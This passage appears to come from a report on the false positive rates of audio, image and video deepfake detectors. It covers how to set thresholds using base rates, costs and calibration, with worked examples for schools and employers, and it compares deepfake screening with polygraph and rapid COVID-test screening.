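Meetings are closer to what an employer would screen. *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026) reports a test of two open detectors on 40 genuine one-minute excerpts from AMI, a standard research collection of recorded meetings. One detector flagged 1.7% of the seconds and the other 0.4%, but an employer would care how many meetings contained a flag. The 1.7% rate is about 41 of the 2,400 seconds. A system that flagged any meeting with a suspicious second would flag 1 of the 40 excerpts if those seconds all fell in the same one,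 but could flag all 40 if they were spread out.

Other work finds that conversation is especially difficult for detectors. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) paired nine collections of genuine speech with fakes from more than 150 speech generators. Detectors are usually tested on a single pool of recordings, mostly of people reading aloud in quiet rooms. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) regrouped the first paper's results for the strongest of its three detectors. Errors were highest for meetings, interviews and social media clips and lowest for read speech, and they rose sharply for generators released in 2024.

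Their measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector flags the same share of genuine clips as it misses of fakes. Finding that threshold requires knowing which clips are fake, so no employer can set it exactly for its own calls. The measure also combines false positives with missed fakes. If a company keeps its threshold fixed, better speech generators increase missed fakes but don't change how often it flags real employees, whose voices and scores stay the same. False positives then rise only if the company or vendor lowers the threshold to catch more fakes. The gap between meetings and read speech, however, must come from the genuine recordings, because Berisha and colleagues compared both kinds of speech with the same fakes. This gap is compatible with the low false positive rates on the AMI excerpts, since a detector can flag few meetings at one threshold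 and still miss many fakes at that threshold.

Human listeners are not clearly better than classifiers at recognising genuine recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026), 1,768 participants recognised only 64.1% of genuine clips as genuine, down from 72.7% in 2021, while a reference detector was more than 94.5% accurate in every condition.

### Why classifiers flag genuine recordings

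A classifier learns any feature that separates the fakes in its training data from the genuine recordings, even one unrelated to forgery. Müller and Debus showed this with watermarks, the inaudible marks that many speech generators add to their output. They trained two copies of a detector on the same speech, except that all the fakes in one copy's training data carried a watermark. That copy later flagged 58% of genuine clips that carried the mark, while the other flagged 0.3%. The commercial detector they tested was less affected, flagging 13 of 100 genuine English clips when they carried one type of watermark, up from 4 without it. The vendor confirmed that its training data had contained a lot of speech marked that way. Retraining the research detector with the mark on both genuine and fake speech removed the effect.

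Few genuine recordings carry a watermark, but most have been through other software, which can cause the same confusion.

Messaging apps usually recompress videos to make them smaller. This removes faint detail, including the camera sensor's natural noise, and leaves blocky patterns and smooth patches. Some classifiers treat missing noise or smooth skin as signs of AI generation. Pirogov and Artemev found direct evidence of this when they compressed the fakes in their test but not the genuine photographs. For the detector MAT, on one collection, the chance that a random fake scored higher than a random genuine photograph rose from 49% to 72%, even though compression destroys evidence of forgery and should have made the fakes harder to spot. The detector was responding to the compression, so a compressed genuine photograph would presumably have scored higher too.

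Heavy compression also hurts video detectors. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports that, on the same measure, the average performance of 15 detectors fell from 68% to 45% on a test set whose genuine videos came from YouTube, and by 8 and 13 points on two other sets. At 45%, a genuine video is more likely than a fake one to get the higher score for being fake. In speech, *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) reports that three detectors that normally relied on different cues all mistook heavy compression for synthesis.

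Lin and colleagues found that further compression, blurring or rotation usually made little difference to their detectors. They suggest this was because social media platforms had already processed the files. Their measure compares fakes with genuine items given the same treatment, so it wouldn't show a rise in the scores of both groups. Such a rise would produce more false positives at a fixed threshold.

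Employees often film a monitor because they can't export the original clip, as someone did with the vaping video in Raffaela Spone's case. The screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's and create wavy patterns, the lighting flickers, and the phone compresses the result again. The classifier then examines this copy instead of the original. Playing a voice message aloud and recording it on another phone similarly adds the sound of the loudspeaker and the room.

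Zhu and colleagues also ran the detector from their test of enhanced speech on a collection they describe as replayed real speech. Its accuracy was 8.7%, but it is unclear which kind of error it made. Their description implies that the correct label was "genuine", in which case the detector wrongly flagged 91% of the recordings. But they discuss the result as a failure against replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording to deceive a voice check. If the correct label was "fake", the detector wrongly passed 91%.

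**Phone cameras and filters.** Modern phones combine several exposures, remove noise, sharpen edges and smooth skin before saving a picture, and filters alter it further. Rettinger and colleagues found that a strongly coloured object against a contrasting background in one genuine photograph set off several of InVID & WeVerify's detectors at once. In another case, Forensically flagged a building's repeated pattern as a sign of copying and pasting. The researchers also found that ordinary resizing and recompression regularly looked like tampering in the forensic tools.

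Face-sharpening software can raise or lower a detector's scores. When Pirogov and Artemev applied it to their fakes, the detector RECCE became much better at identifying them, but a detector trained on FaceForensics++ gave most of them lower scores than the genuine photographs. One product might therefore rate a real applicant with a beauty filter as fake, and another might rate them as unusually authentic.

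Noise suppression in conferencing software removes hums, keyboard clicks and the faint sound of the room between words. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* reports that one detector, AASIST, often treats unusually clean silence as a strong sign of a fake, and that several detectors treat breathing as a sign of a real speaker. Software that silences the gaps and removes breaths would therefore make real speech seem more fake to these detectors. Some newer tools also rebuild the voice with a generative model, which can leave the same traces as a fake. That helps explain why enhanced speech was falsely flagged in the test by Zhu and colleagues.

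### When testers disagree about what is genuine

Some false positives depend on how a test labels edited photographs. NewsGuard's auditors counted news photographs with AI-improved lighting as authentic, so a tool that flagged them made a mistake. Deshmukh and colleagues counted real photographs edited with Samsung's AI phone tools as fake, and they call these the hardest images in their collection because only a small part of each is synthetic. The two decisions are not necessarily inconsistent, since blurring a background alters less than generating an object. But a vendor that trained its product to catch phone edits would tend to do well on Deshmukh and colleagues' test and badly on NewsGuard's.

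Speech detectors can also flag genuine recordings as fake. Zhu and colleagues tested a detector on genuine recordings that researchers had converted into a compact representation and then back into sound with a vocoder, the component that produces the final audio in many speech generators. They counted the results as genuine because the words, speaker and delivery stayed the same. The detector flagged 98% of the recordings in one such collection as fake and 90% in another. Other developers train detectors on this kind of speech because it helps them catch fakes. Zhu and colleagues warn that this practice will increase false positives as more everyday software processes voices in a similar way.

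Lin and colleagues labeled hard cases, such as real news broadcasts that showed a deepfake and real war footage with a caption giving the wrong place, by the main message of the whole item. They excluded a few that remained ambiguous. They also counted memes and simple edits as fakes, although many detectors are designed to detect only AI. That is reasonable for studying political misinformation, but an HR officer deciding whether a supervisor said something needs Jia and colleagues' narrower rule, under which the only question is whether AI changed the thing in dispute.

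### Differences between groups of people

Sex, age, language and health all affect the voice, and detectors may make different mistakes for different people. *SCDF* (2025) reports that speech detectors made fewer errors on women than on men, which seems to contradict the higher false positive rates for women in *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*. Both results can be right because *SCDF* calculates an equal error rate for each group, which in effect gives each group its own threshold.

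Suppose that genuine clips of women score up to 0.6 and fake ones score higher, while for men the dividing line is 0.4. A detector with a separate threshold for each group would make no errors. With a shared threshold of 0.5, it would flag genuine clips of women that score between 0.5 and 0.6 and miss fake clips of men that score between 0.4 and 0.5. Employers' products generally apply the same threshold to everyone, so the comparison at a shared threshold is the relevant one for a woman on a call.

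*SCDF* reports that detectors were less likely to catch fakes of older speakers. This puts older people at greater risk of being accused because others believe a cloned voice, as happened to the Pikesville principal. The study also found that detectors recognised fakes better in some languages than in others.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on the language spoken. Their detector was about 80% accurate on two multilingual collections made up mostly of English and other European languages, but 26% accurate on a Japanese one. The 26% figure combines both kinds of error, so it could mean that the detector flagged many real Japanese speakers or that it missed most of the fakes. The detector was 96% accurate on a collection of accented speech, which Zhu and colleagues describe as English although its title refers to Latin American accents in Spanish.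 Only two of the speech collections they reviewed explicitly covered different accents. A good result on one set of accents is little evidence that the detector would be accurate for a Nigerian or Indian applicant.

*HCFD* (2026) warns that illnesses affecting speech change its rhythm and articulation, which can cause detectors trained on healthy speakers to fail. It says these changes hide the traces left by a generator, which would mostly cause missed fakes. But a detector trained only on fluent speakers might also mistake an unusual rhythm for a sign of fakery and flag a genuine recording. Zhu and colleagues raise the same worry about laughter and strong emotion, which few datasets contain. This could affect someone who stammers, or someone who is crying in a recording she submits as evidence of abuse.

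Evidence on skin tone is the weakest. Pirogov and Artemev chose FairFace, one of their photo collections, because it balances ethnicity and age, but they published only each detector's overall results for it. Lin and colleagues included three detectors designed to even out errors between demographic groups. By the derivation above, those three flagged 6, 13 and 15 of the 15 genuine images, so the design didn't prevent false positives in general. Neither study shows whether detectors flag darker-skinned people more often, so an employer that screens video interviews has good reason to ask its vendor for false positive rates by skin tone.

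### How many genuine recordings a claim needs

Three commercial services flagged none of the 21 genuine images in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, but this doesn't show that their false positive rates are zero. A service that flagged 10% of such images in the long run would still have an 11% chance of flagging none of the 21 (0.9²¹ = 0.11).

If a classifier's true false positive rate is f and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of n genuine recordings is (1 − f)ⁿ. When a test finds no false positives, setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For small rates, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

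| Genuine recordings tested, with no flags | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 21 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 167,000 | 0.0018% |

The last row is the rate that the firm with 50,000 video meetings and one cloned executive would need for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. None of the independent tests of commercial products described here included more than 100 genuine recordings, so none could support even a claim that the rate is as low as 1%.

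The table assumes that none of the n genuine recordings were flagged as fake. If one was, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so a vendor claiming a 0.1% false positive rate would need roughly 4,700 genuine recordings instead of 3,000.

Recordings of the same person do not count as independent evidence. Suppose a vendor tests 3,000 genuine clips, 100 from each of 30 speakers, and the software flags none. If the clips were independent, this would support a claim that the software wrongly flags at most 0.1% of genuine recordings. But if errors cluster on particular voices or microphones, the test is closer to a sample of 30. By the same rule, up to 10% of people could have a voice or headset that causes the software to persistently flag their recordings as fake.

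Pindrop's 20 million audio samples are far more than it needs to support a claimed false positive rate of less than 1%, but only if they resemble the customer's calls. An employer can check this by running the software on calls with several hundred different people whose identity it has already confirmed, using the same conferencing software and the same range of accents and equipment that it expects from applicants. If the software flags 12 of 300 people, its false positive rate on those calls is 4%, even if the vendor advertises less than 1%.

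## Choosing the threshold

The employer whose software flagged 12 of 300 people known to be real can lower that rate by raising the threshold, but the software will then miss more impostors.

Suppose an office tries a classifier on 100 fakes and 1,000 genuine recordings and groups them into bands by score. The last two columns show the error rates if the office sets the threshold at the bottom of each band and flags every recording that scores at or above it.

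| Score | Fakes in this band | Genuine recordings in this band | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 40 | 1 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 70–89 | 35 | 9 | 75% | 1% |
| 50–69 | 15 | 40 | 90% | 5% |
| 30–49 | 6 | 150 | 96% | 20% |
| 0–29 | 4 | 800 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches 35 more fakes and adds nine false flags, while lowering it from 50 to 30 catches only six more and adds 150. The office can choose any threshold in the table, but it needs a better classifier or cleaner recordings to catch more fakes with fewer false flags.

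### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers plot these pairs of rates as an ROC curve, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. They usually summarize the curve by the area under it, or AUC, which equals the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine recording. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier in the table has an AUC of about 0.96.

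A school or employer can use only the far left of the graph, where the classifier flags few genuine recordings. The strip with a false positive rate below 1% is a hundredth of the graph's width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area under the curve (AUC). In the example, it adds about 0.005. A classifier could catch no fakes until it was flagging 1% of genuine recordings and still have an AUC of 0.99.

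A more useful measure is the detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that the classifier flags, say, 1% of the genuine recordings, then reports the share of fakes it catches, which is 75% in the example. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for programs meant to detect AI-written text, uses this as its main measure because false accusations harm writers.

Several tests from 2026 report it for deepfakes. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 openly available detectors on 10,000 videos that they had recompressed as social media platforms do. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) covers seven detectors. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested twelve image detectors on a recent mixture of real and AI-generated pictures. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) includes the commercial detector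 Hive. In July 2026, Miyachi and Uys, in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, evaluated a product of their own company, BitMind, on images and videos that had circulated on social media in 2024.

| Test | Material | Detectors | Fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Video | 18 open models | 0.4% to 14% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Video | 7 models, averaged | 0.4% to 1.7%, depending on the generator |
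| von Stryk and Keuper | Images | 11 published models and a variant of one | 0% to 3.8% |
| Miyachi and Uys (makers' own test) | Video | BitMind | 24% |
| Miyachi and Uys (makers' own test) | Images | BitMind | 58% |
| *SynCred-Bench* | Images | Hive | 75% (at 0.9%) |

In the test by Liu and colleagues, D3 had the highest AUC (0.69) but caught 1.3% of the fakes when the threshold was set to flag 1% of real videos. Flagging 1% of videos at random would have caught 1% of the fakes. WaveRep had a lower AUC (0.64) but caught 14%, so a buyer who chose by AUC would have picked the worse detector for this false positive rate.

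The two commercial products did far better, although they were tested on different material and so can't be ranked against each other. BitMind's figures need extra caution because they come from its makers, although they did publish an unflattering result for video. At the default setting, the system caught 224 of 385 fake videos (58%) and flagged 59 of 429 genuine ones (14%). Lowering the false positive rate to 1% reduced the detection rate to 24%. Since 1% of 429 is about four clips, a few unusual genuine videos could have changed the 24% figure considerably.

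### A rule for setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common fakes are and on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a recording then has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is genuine times the cost of a false positive. Passing it has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is fake times the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

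probability of fake / probability of genuine > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative

The left side is the odds that the recording is fake after the test. Those odds are the odds before the test, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule:

flag when likelihood ratio > (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative) × (1 − p) / p

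According to *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a fuller version in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. This version also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

The next table shows how high the likelihood ratio must be for several base rates and cost ratios. A cost ratio of 5 means that wrongly flagging a genuine recording is five times as bad as missing a fake.

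| Cost ratio | 0.5% fake | 5% fake | 30% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 199 | 19 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 995 | 95 | 12 |

To apply the rule to a recording, the office needs the likelihood ratio of the recording's score, which is the share of fakes that receive such a score divided by the share of genuine recordings that do. In the first table, this ratio is 400 for scores of 90 or more (40% against 0.1%), about 39 for scores from 70 to 89, and 3.75 for scores from 50 to 69. If the cost ratio is 5 and 30% of disputed files are fake, the bar is 12, so the office should set the threshold at 70. If 0.5% of screened files are fake, the bar is 995. Even the highest scores have a ratio below this, so the office should not flag anything.

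Flagging nothing can do less harm than using a threshold of 50. Suppose a missed fake counts as 1 unit of harm and a false flag as 5. If the office screens 10,000 files, 50 of them fake, a threshold of 50 misses 5 fakes and wrongly flags about 498 genuine files, for a total of about 2,500 units. Flagging nothing misses all 50 fakes, for a total of 50 units.

A much better classifier could reach the required ratio of 995 between the share of fakes it catches and the share of genuine files it flags. If it caught 40% of the fakes, it could flag no more than about 0.04% of genuine files. Confirming a rate that low would require testing about 7,500 genuine recordings with no false flags.

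### Correcting a score for the base rate

Products rarely report a likelihood ratio. They give a percentage, often with a default threshold of 50%. A score is calibrated if it matches how often recordings with that score are fake, so that 90% of recordings scored at 90% are fake. But a score can be calibrated only for a particular mix of real and fake recordings. The 98% score in the earlier example was calibrated on data that was half fake, so in screening, where fakes were rarer, it meant only about a 20% chance that the recording was fake.

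Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for the correction. It is simplest in odds:

corrected odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of a fake among the office's files / odds of a fake in the calibration set)

Suppose a file scores 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and half the calibration set was fake. A screened file has odds of 1 to 199 of being fake before scoring, so the corrected odds are 9 to 199, a probability of 4.3%. A disputed file with odds of 3 to 7 before scoring has corrected odds of 27 to 7, or 79%.

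If a false accusation is five times as bad as a missed fake, the office should flag a file only if the corrected probability that it is fake is above 5/6, or 83%. That requires a raw score of about 92% for disputed files and 99.9% for screened ones. A threshold of 50% would be right if half the files were fake and the two errors were equally bad.

The formula assumes that only the mix of fakes and genuine recordings has changed. If the office's genuine files are more muffled than the maker's, the score will still mislead. The formula also assumes that the score was already calibrated. BitMind applies no calibration step, and its scores on the 2024 social media material averaged about 65%, although about 87% of the items were fake. On a large collection of compressed and altered images, its scores were badly overconfident.

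Voice detectors have the same problem. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the organisers' account of an international challenge for detecting fake speech, reports that the challenge exposed calibration as a "hitherto ignored issue". *WeDefense* (2026) reports that recalibrating one detector cut its error score on the challenge's test recordings from 0.417 to 0.224. On the recordings used for the recalibration, the score fell from 0.121 to 0.047, so the recalibrated detector still performed far worse on new material.

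A detector's default threshold can put it anywhere on its curve. In the test by Liu and colleagues, one detector flagged every video at its default threshold, while another caught 0.4% of the fakes. Deshmukh and colleagues found an equally wide spread among free image detectors.

### Three hard cases

The costs depend on what the institution does after a flag. Suppose someone who looks and sounds like the finance director joins a video call and asks a clerk to transfer money. The clerk can call the director back on a known number, which costs about $10 of staff time. Suppose also that one such request in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and that the firm uses the stronger classifier from the earlier examples, which has a likelihood ratio of 45 for a flag and about 0.1 for no flag.

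For a transfer of $2 million, the bar is (10 / 2,000,000) × 999, or about 0.005. Even an unflagged call is above it, so the clerk should call back regardless of the classifier's result. The same is true of any transfer over roughly $100,000. Below about $220, a call-back isn't worth making even after a flag. The classifier affects the decision only for transfers between those amounts. Elkan similarly notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

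In the second case, the school has no low-risk response. A pupil gives the deputy head a phone video that seems to show a teaching assistant hitting another child. If the school wrongly treats the video as fake, it may leave children with someone who hits them and punish the pupil who reported it. If the video is fake and the school believes it, an innocent assistant may lose their career. Suppose the school judges the first error five times as bad as the second and thinks that one such video in ten is fake. It would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 45 to treat the video as fake. At the 1% setting, BitMind's flags on video have an average likelihood ratio of only about 24 by its makers' own figures, and the ratio would probably be lower for a shaky clip filmed through a classroom door.

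The school therefore has no good reason to drop the complaint because of a flag, and the lack of a flag shouldn't be enough to dismiss the assistant. If a flag leads only to a request for the original file, it does much less harm and the school can use a lower threshold, provided that it investigates the allegation in the meantime.

In the third case, an employer must decide whether to end a job interview after a flag. Suppose one applicant in 50 is an impostor, hiring an impostor costs $50,000, and losing a genuine applicant costs only $200 because there are plenty of others. The bar is (200 / 50,000) × 49, or about 0.2. With the scores in the first table, the employer would set the threshold at 30 and turn away a fifth of its genuine applicants.

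That calculation leaves out the cost to the applicant. If losing the interview costs a genuine applicant $10,000 in expected earnings, the bar rises to about 10 and the threshold to 70, which turns away 1%. If the employer also checks identity before making any offer, an impostor who gets through the interview wastes only an hour of the interviewer's time, say $100. The bar is then about 5,000, which is too high for any score to justify ending the interview.

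### Whose costs count

People who fight fraud and people who worry about false accusations often disagree about which error is worse. *QBFF* (2026) reports that ASVspoof 5 treats accepting a fake voice as ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine speaker and assumes that 5% of recordings are fake. *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) gives the resulting weight as 1.90, which is the likelihood ratio required to call a recording fake. Someone who thought a false positive was five times as bad as a miss would require a ratio of 95 at the same base rate.

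Some of this disagreement disappears once each side says what a flag will lead to. A bank customer whose voice log-in fails can usually prove who she is another way, so a low threshold does her little harm. Liu and colleagues defend the 1% limit with a different situation in mind, arguing that each false accusation harms a person. Jia and colleagues reconcile the two positions by arguing that a threshold is meaningful only in relation to the action it triggers, and that the evidence must be stronger for a loss of income than for a public label, and stronger still for a named attribution.

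But a real conflict remains in the job interview. The employer bears the loss from a missed impostor, while the applicant bears most of the loss from a false flag. An employer that considers only its own losses will choose a low threshold and may be acting rationally. Fraud teams can fairly reply that misses also harm individuals, such as the colleague whose face an impostor used. Still, a company can insure itself against fraud or add another check before it pays, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know about the flag can do neither. This is a good reason to count the applicant's loss in full, even though it never appears in the employer's accounts.

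A deeper objection is that a child's safety, a teacher's career and a sum of money have no common scale. Elkan notes that costs can be measured in units other than money, such as time or the severity of an illness, as long as they all have the same baseline. Swets and colleagues suggest the easier method of estimating only the ratio of the two harms. A school might be able to agree that wrongly disbelieving a child is about five times as bad as the other error without putting a value on either.

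Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of missing a fake and the harm of accusing an innocent person, even if the office never names one. With a score calibrated on half-fake data, a threshold of 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. An office that uses this threshold for screening, where there are 199 genuine files for every fake, is acting as if missing a fake were 199 times as bad as accusing an innocent person. Few offices would defend that judgment if asked about it directly.

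Another way to avoid weighing the harms, also described by Swets and colleagues, is to cap the false positive rate and then catch as many fakes as possible. A cap is easy to explain and protects genuine submitters as a group. But the cap doesn't depend on the base rate, so it does not limit the share of accusations that are wrong. With BitMind's figures for images, a 58% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, about 96% of flags would be right if 30% of the images were fake, but only 23% would be right if 0.5% were fake.

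### A middle band of "no result"

A classifier can use two thresholds and report no result for files that score between them, leaving those to a person. Jia and colleagues recommend such an abstention region when the data provide too little support, and an explicit "unknown" status for files whose history is incomplete.

The cost rule can set both thresholds. Suppose a missed fake counts as 1, a false flag as 5, and the time spent looking into an unresolved file as 0.5. Flagging is then better than giving no result only if 5 times the probability that the file is genuine is below 0.5, which means the file must be more than 90% likely to be fake. Passing the file is best if it is less than 50% likely to be fake. Between 50% and 90%, the classifier should give no result.

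With the scores in the first table and 100 disputed files, the office would flag scores of 70 or more and give no result for scores from 50 to 69, which would cover only about seven files. The no-result option makes a larger difference when the office screens 10,000 files. The office still should not flag any of them, but it can give "no result" for scores of 90 or more. This makes the classifier useful for screening, because someone can look into about 30 files, of which 20 are fake, without anybody having been accused.

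The wording of the result affects whether a middle category works. Reality Defender's web application labels its middle category "Suspicious", and an HR officer who sees that word applied to an employee's video may well treat it as a weak flag. "No result" is more accurate, but someone whose headset or accent always produces middling scores will still have to explain their recordings repeatedly.

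A classifier also needs a middle band of scores for which it abstains. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that detectors' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, so a new type of fake may get a confident low score and fall outside that band.

### Why thresholds go stale

A threshold is set using particular fakes and genuine recordings, and it can become wrong as either changes. Von Stryk and Keuper collected 9,115 real smartphone photographs and ran a detector called UnivFD on them at two thresholds. They set each threshold on a different set of real and fake images, so that UnivFD flagged real images at the same rate as it missed fakes. With the threshold from a set of older fakes, UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs. With the threshold from a 2026 set, it flagged 39.1%. However, at the older threshold it caught almost none of the newer fakes.

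An office that keeps its threshold fixed while generators improve may therefore not notice how many fakes it is missing. Retraining the detector helps. On a fixed set of images from recent generators, the AUC of BitMind's detector rose from 0.84 for the November 2025 version to 0.90 for the April 2026 version, though its makers acknowledge that the newer version was trained on output from those generators. A new version also scores genuine recordings differently, so the office has to measure its false positive rate again after each update.

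Genuine recordings change as people buy new phones and software. Von Stryk and Keuper expected detectors to falsely flag photographs more often when they came from phones with heavier AI processing, but only two of the twelve detectors did, and four flagged them less often. This is weak reassurance for a school in 2026, because all the phones with heavy processing in their sample dated from 2018 to 2020, and only 212 of the more than 900,000 photographs in their full pool were identifiably from phones released in 2021 or later.

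Video settings such as frame rate also affect how many genuine clips a detector flags at a given threshold. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, set detectors to flag 5% of the genuine clips in one collection, then tested them on genuine clips from others. Every detector flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one other collection, and one flagged every clip in a collection distributed at three frames a second. Another flagged 5% of a set of genuine clips at their normal frame rate and 72% after the researchers reduced it to eight frames a second. A job applicant whose connection drops frames could plausibly be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

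Cakiroglu and colleagues also tested a remedy. They reset each threshold using between 231 and 3,000 genuine videos from the new collection, and the average false positive rate returned to between 4.1% and 6.8%. A school or employer could do the same with recordings it knows to be genuine, without needing any fakes. But resetting the thresholds also reduced the number of fakes caught. One weak detector's detection rate fell from 39% to 22%, while the strongest detector's stayed at 99%.

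Resetting the threshold corrects the average false positive rate, but it can still leave some people wrongly flagged more often than others. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) examines video of real conversations, with thresholds reset so that detectors flagged about 5% of all genuine footage. The detectors still tended to flag people more often while they were silent than while they were speaking. In a job interview, that would make applicants more likely to be flagged while listening to questions. An employer might reduce the problem by scoring only footage of the applicant talking, with a threshold set on the same kind of footage.

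## What other screening programmes found

No school or employer seems to have published what share of its deepfake flags were correct. In older screening programmes, governments and employers tested thousands of people for spying, infections or drug use without prior grounds for suspicion. In several of these programmes, a reliable second test showed how often the first was wrong.

### Lie detectors

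A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used polygraphs to look for spies among its staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed the practice with a hypothetical population of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which was better than its committee expected of any real polygraph, and calculated the results at two thresholds.

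| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures that are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The first setting flags 1,606 people, eight of whom are spies. The second clears nearly all the loyal staff but misses eight of the ten spies, and 19 out of 20 people it flags are still loyal.

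The committee also compared screening employees with testing criminal suspects, assuming a less accurate polygraph and a threshold at which half the liars fail. If half the suspects are guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If one employee in 1,000 is lying about a serious security breach, only 0.4% of those who fail are lying. Failing this test has a likelihood ratio of a little over 4, about the same as a flag from the weaker classifier in the earlier examples.

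The evidence for the polygraph had the same gap as the evidence for deepfake classifiers. The 57 studies that the committee used to estimate accuracy all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and the committee refused to apply their results to screening. The committee also had reason to think that truthful people from stigmatised groups, or people whom others already believe guilty, may show the reactions that examiners expect of liars. A classifier has an advantage here, because its score for a file doesn't depend on what HR thinks of the person who sent it.

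One argument for screening is that people who believe a polygraph works may confess, or may never apply for the job, even if the test itself catches no one. The National Research Council accepted that this deterrent effect probably exists, but warned that managers who believe in the test may relax other precautions. An employer could defend scanning job interviews in the same way, provided that applicants know about it. If the interviewer hides the detector's panel and invents a technical fault, as in Reality Defender's guide for interviewers, the scan loses its deterrent effect but can still lead to false accusations.

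The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees. If agencies used them at all, they should treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation, "not as a basis for personnel action". The committee noted that doctors who screen for rare conditions have either a far more accurate test or a better follow-up test for people who screen positive, and polygraph screening had neither. The Energy Department later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If every spy were among those still tested, the base rate would rise about ninefold. A failed test would then be more likely to be correct, but most people who failed would still not be spies.

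Congress had already barred most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act became law in June 1988 and took effect that December, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). These employers may not request a test or punish anyone for refusing one, as the department's *Employee Rights* notice explains. Governments are exempt, which is why the Energy Department could continue testing. Private employers have some exemptions too, including one for testing an employee whom they reasonably suspect of involvement in a specific loss, such as a theft, so the law permits some targeted testing where it forbids screening.

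The Act probably doesn't cover deepfake classifiers, since they assess a recording, not the honesty of the person in it. But an applicant who loses a job because of a flag is in much the same position as one who lost one because of a polygraph test in 1987.

### Rapid COVID-19 tests at work

Laboratories could check positive rapid antigen tests for COVID-19 with PCR, a slower and much more sensitive test for the virus's genetic material, so they could count the false positives. PCR can also be wrong, because a swab can miss the virus.

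Contagion's *High False-Positive Rate with Rapid Antigen Test for SARS-CoV-2* (2022) describes the largest workplace programme of the four compared here, a Canadian one analysed by the economist Joshua Gans and colleagues. *Comparative Effectiveness of Single vs Repeated Rapid SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Testing* covers another employee programme, and *Multicenter Postimplementation Assessment of the Positive Predictive Value* covers staff at care sites in Alberta. The English figures are official statistics cited by Hughes, Bird and colleagues (2022) in *Rapid antigen testing in COVID-19 management for school-aged children*.

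| People tested | Rapid tests | Share positive | Positives checked by PCR | Share of those that PCR confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian workplaces, January–October 2021 | 903,408 | 0.15% | 1,103 | 58% |
| Employee programme, November 2020–October 2021 | 179,127 | 0.35% | 623 | 38% |
| Alberta care staff, February–May 2021 | 71,847 | 0.12% | 87 | 45% |
| English secondary pupils, 4–10 March 2021 | About 2.8 million | 0.05% | About 640 | 38% |

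The Canadian programme found 462 false positives in more than 900,000 tests, a false positive rate of about 0.05%. Yet 42% of the positive results checked with PCR were false, because very few of the people tested were infected.

One faulty batch of a test made by Abbott caused 278 of the 462 false positives in the Canadian programme, all at two of its 537 workplaces. Of the other 825 positives that were checked, 184 (22%) were false. The programme required a PCR test within 24 hours of a positive, and Gans and colleagues argue that checking this quickly lets an organisation spot a faulty batch, discard it and send people back to work.

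Every customer receives a new version of a deepfake classifier on the same day, as if it were a single batch of test kits. If the update made the software wrongly flag people using a popular headset, flags would rise everywhere at once, and without a reliable second test the rise would look like a wave of impostors. A firm that logs the software version, site and equipment for each flag could at least see whether all its flags came from one office.

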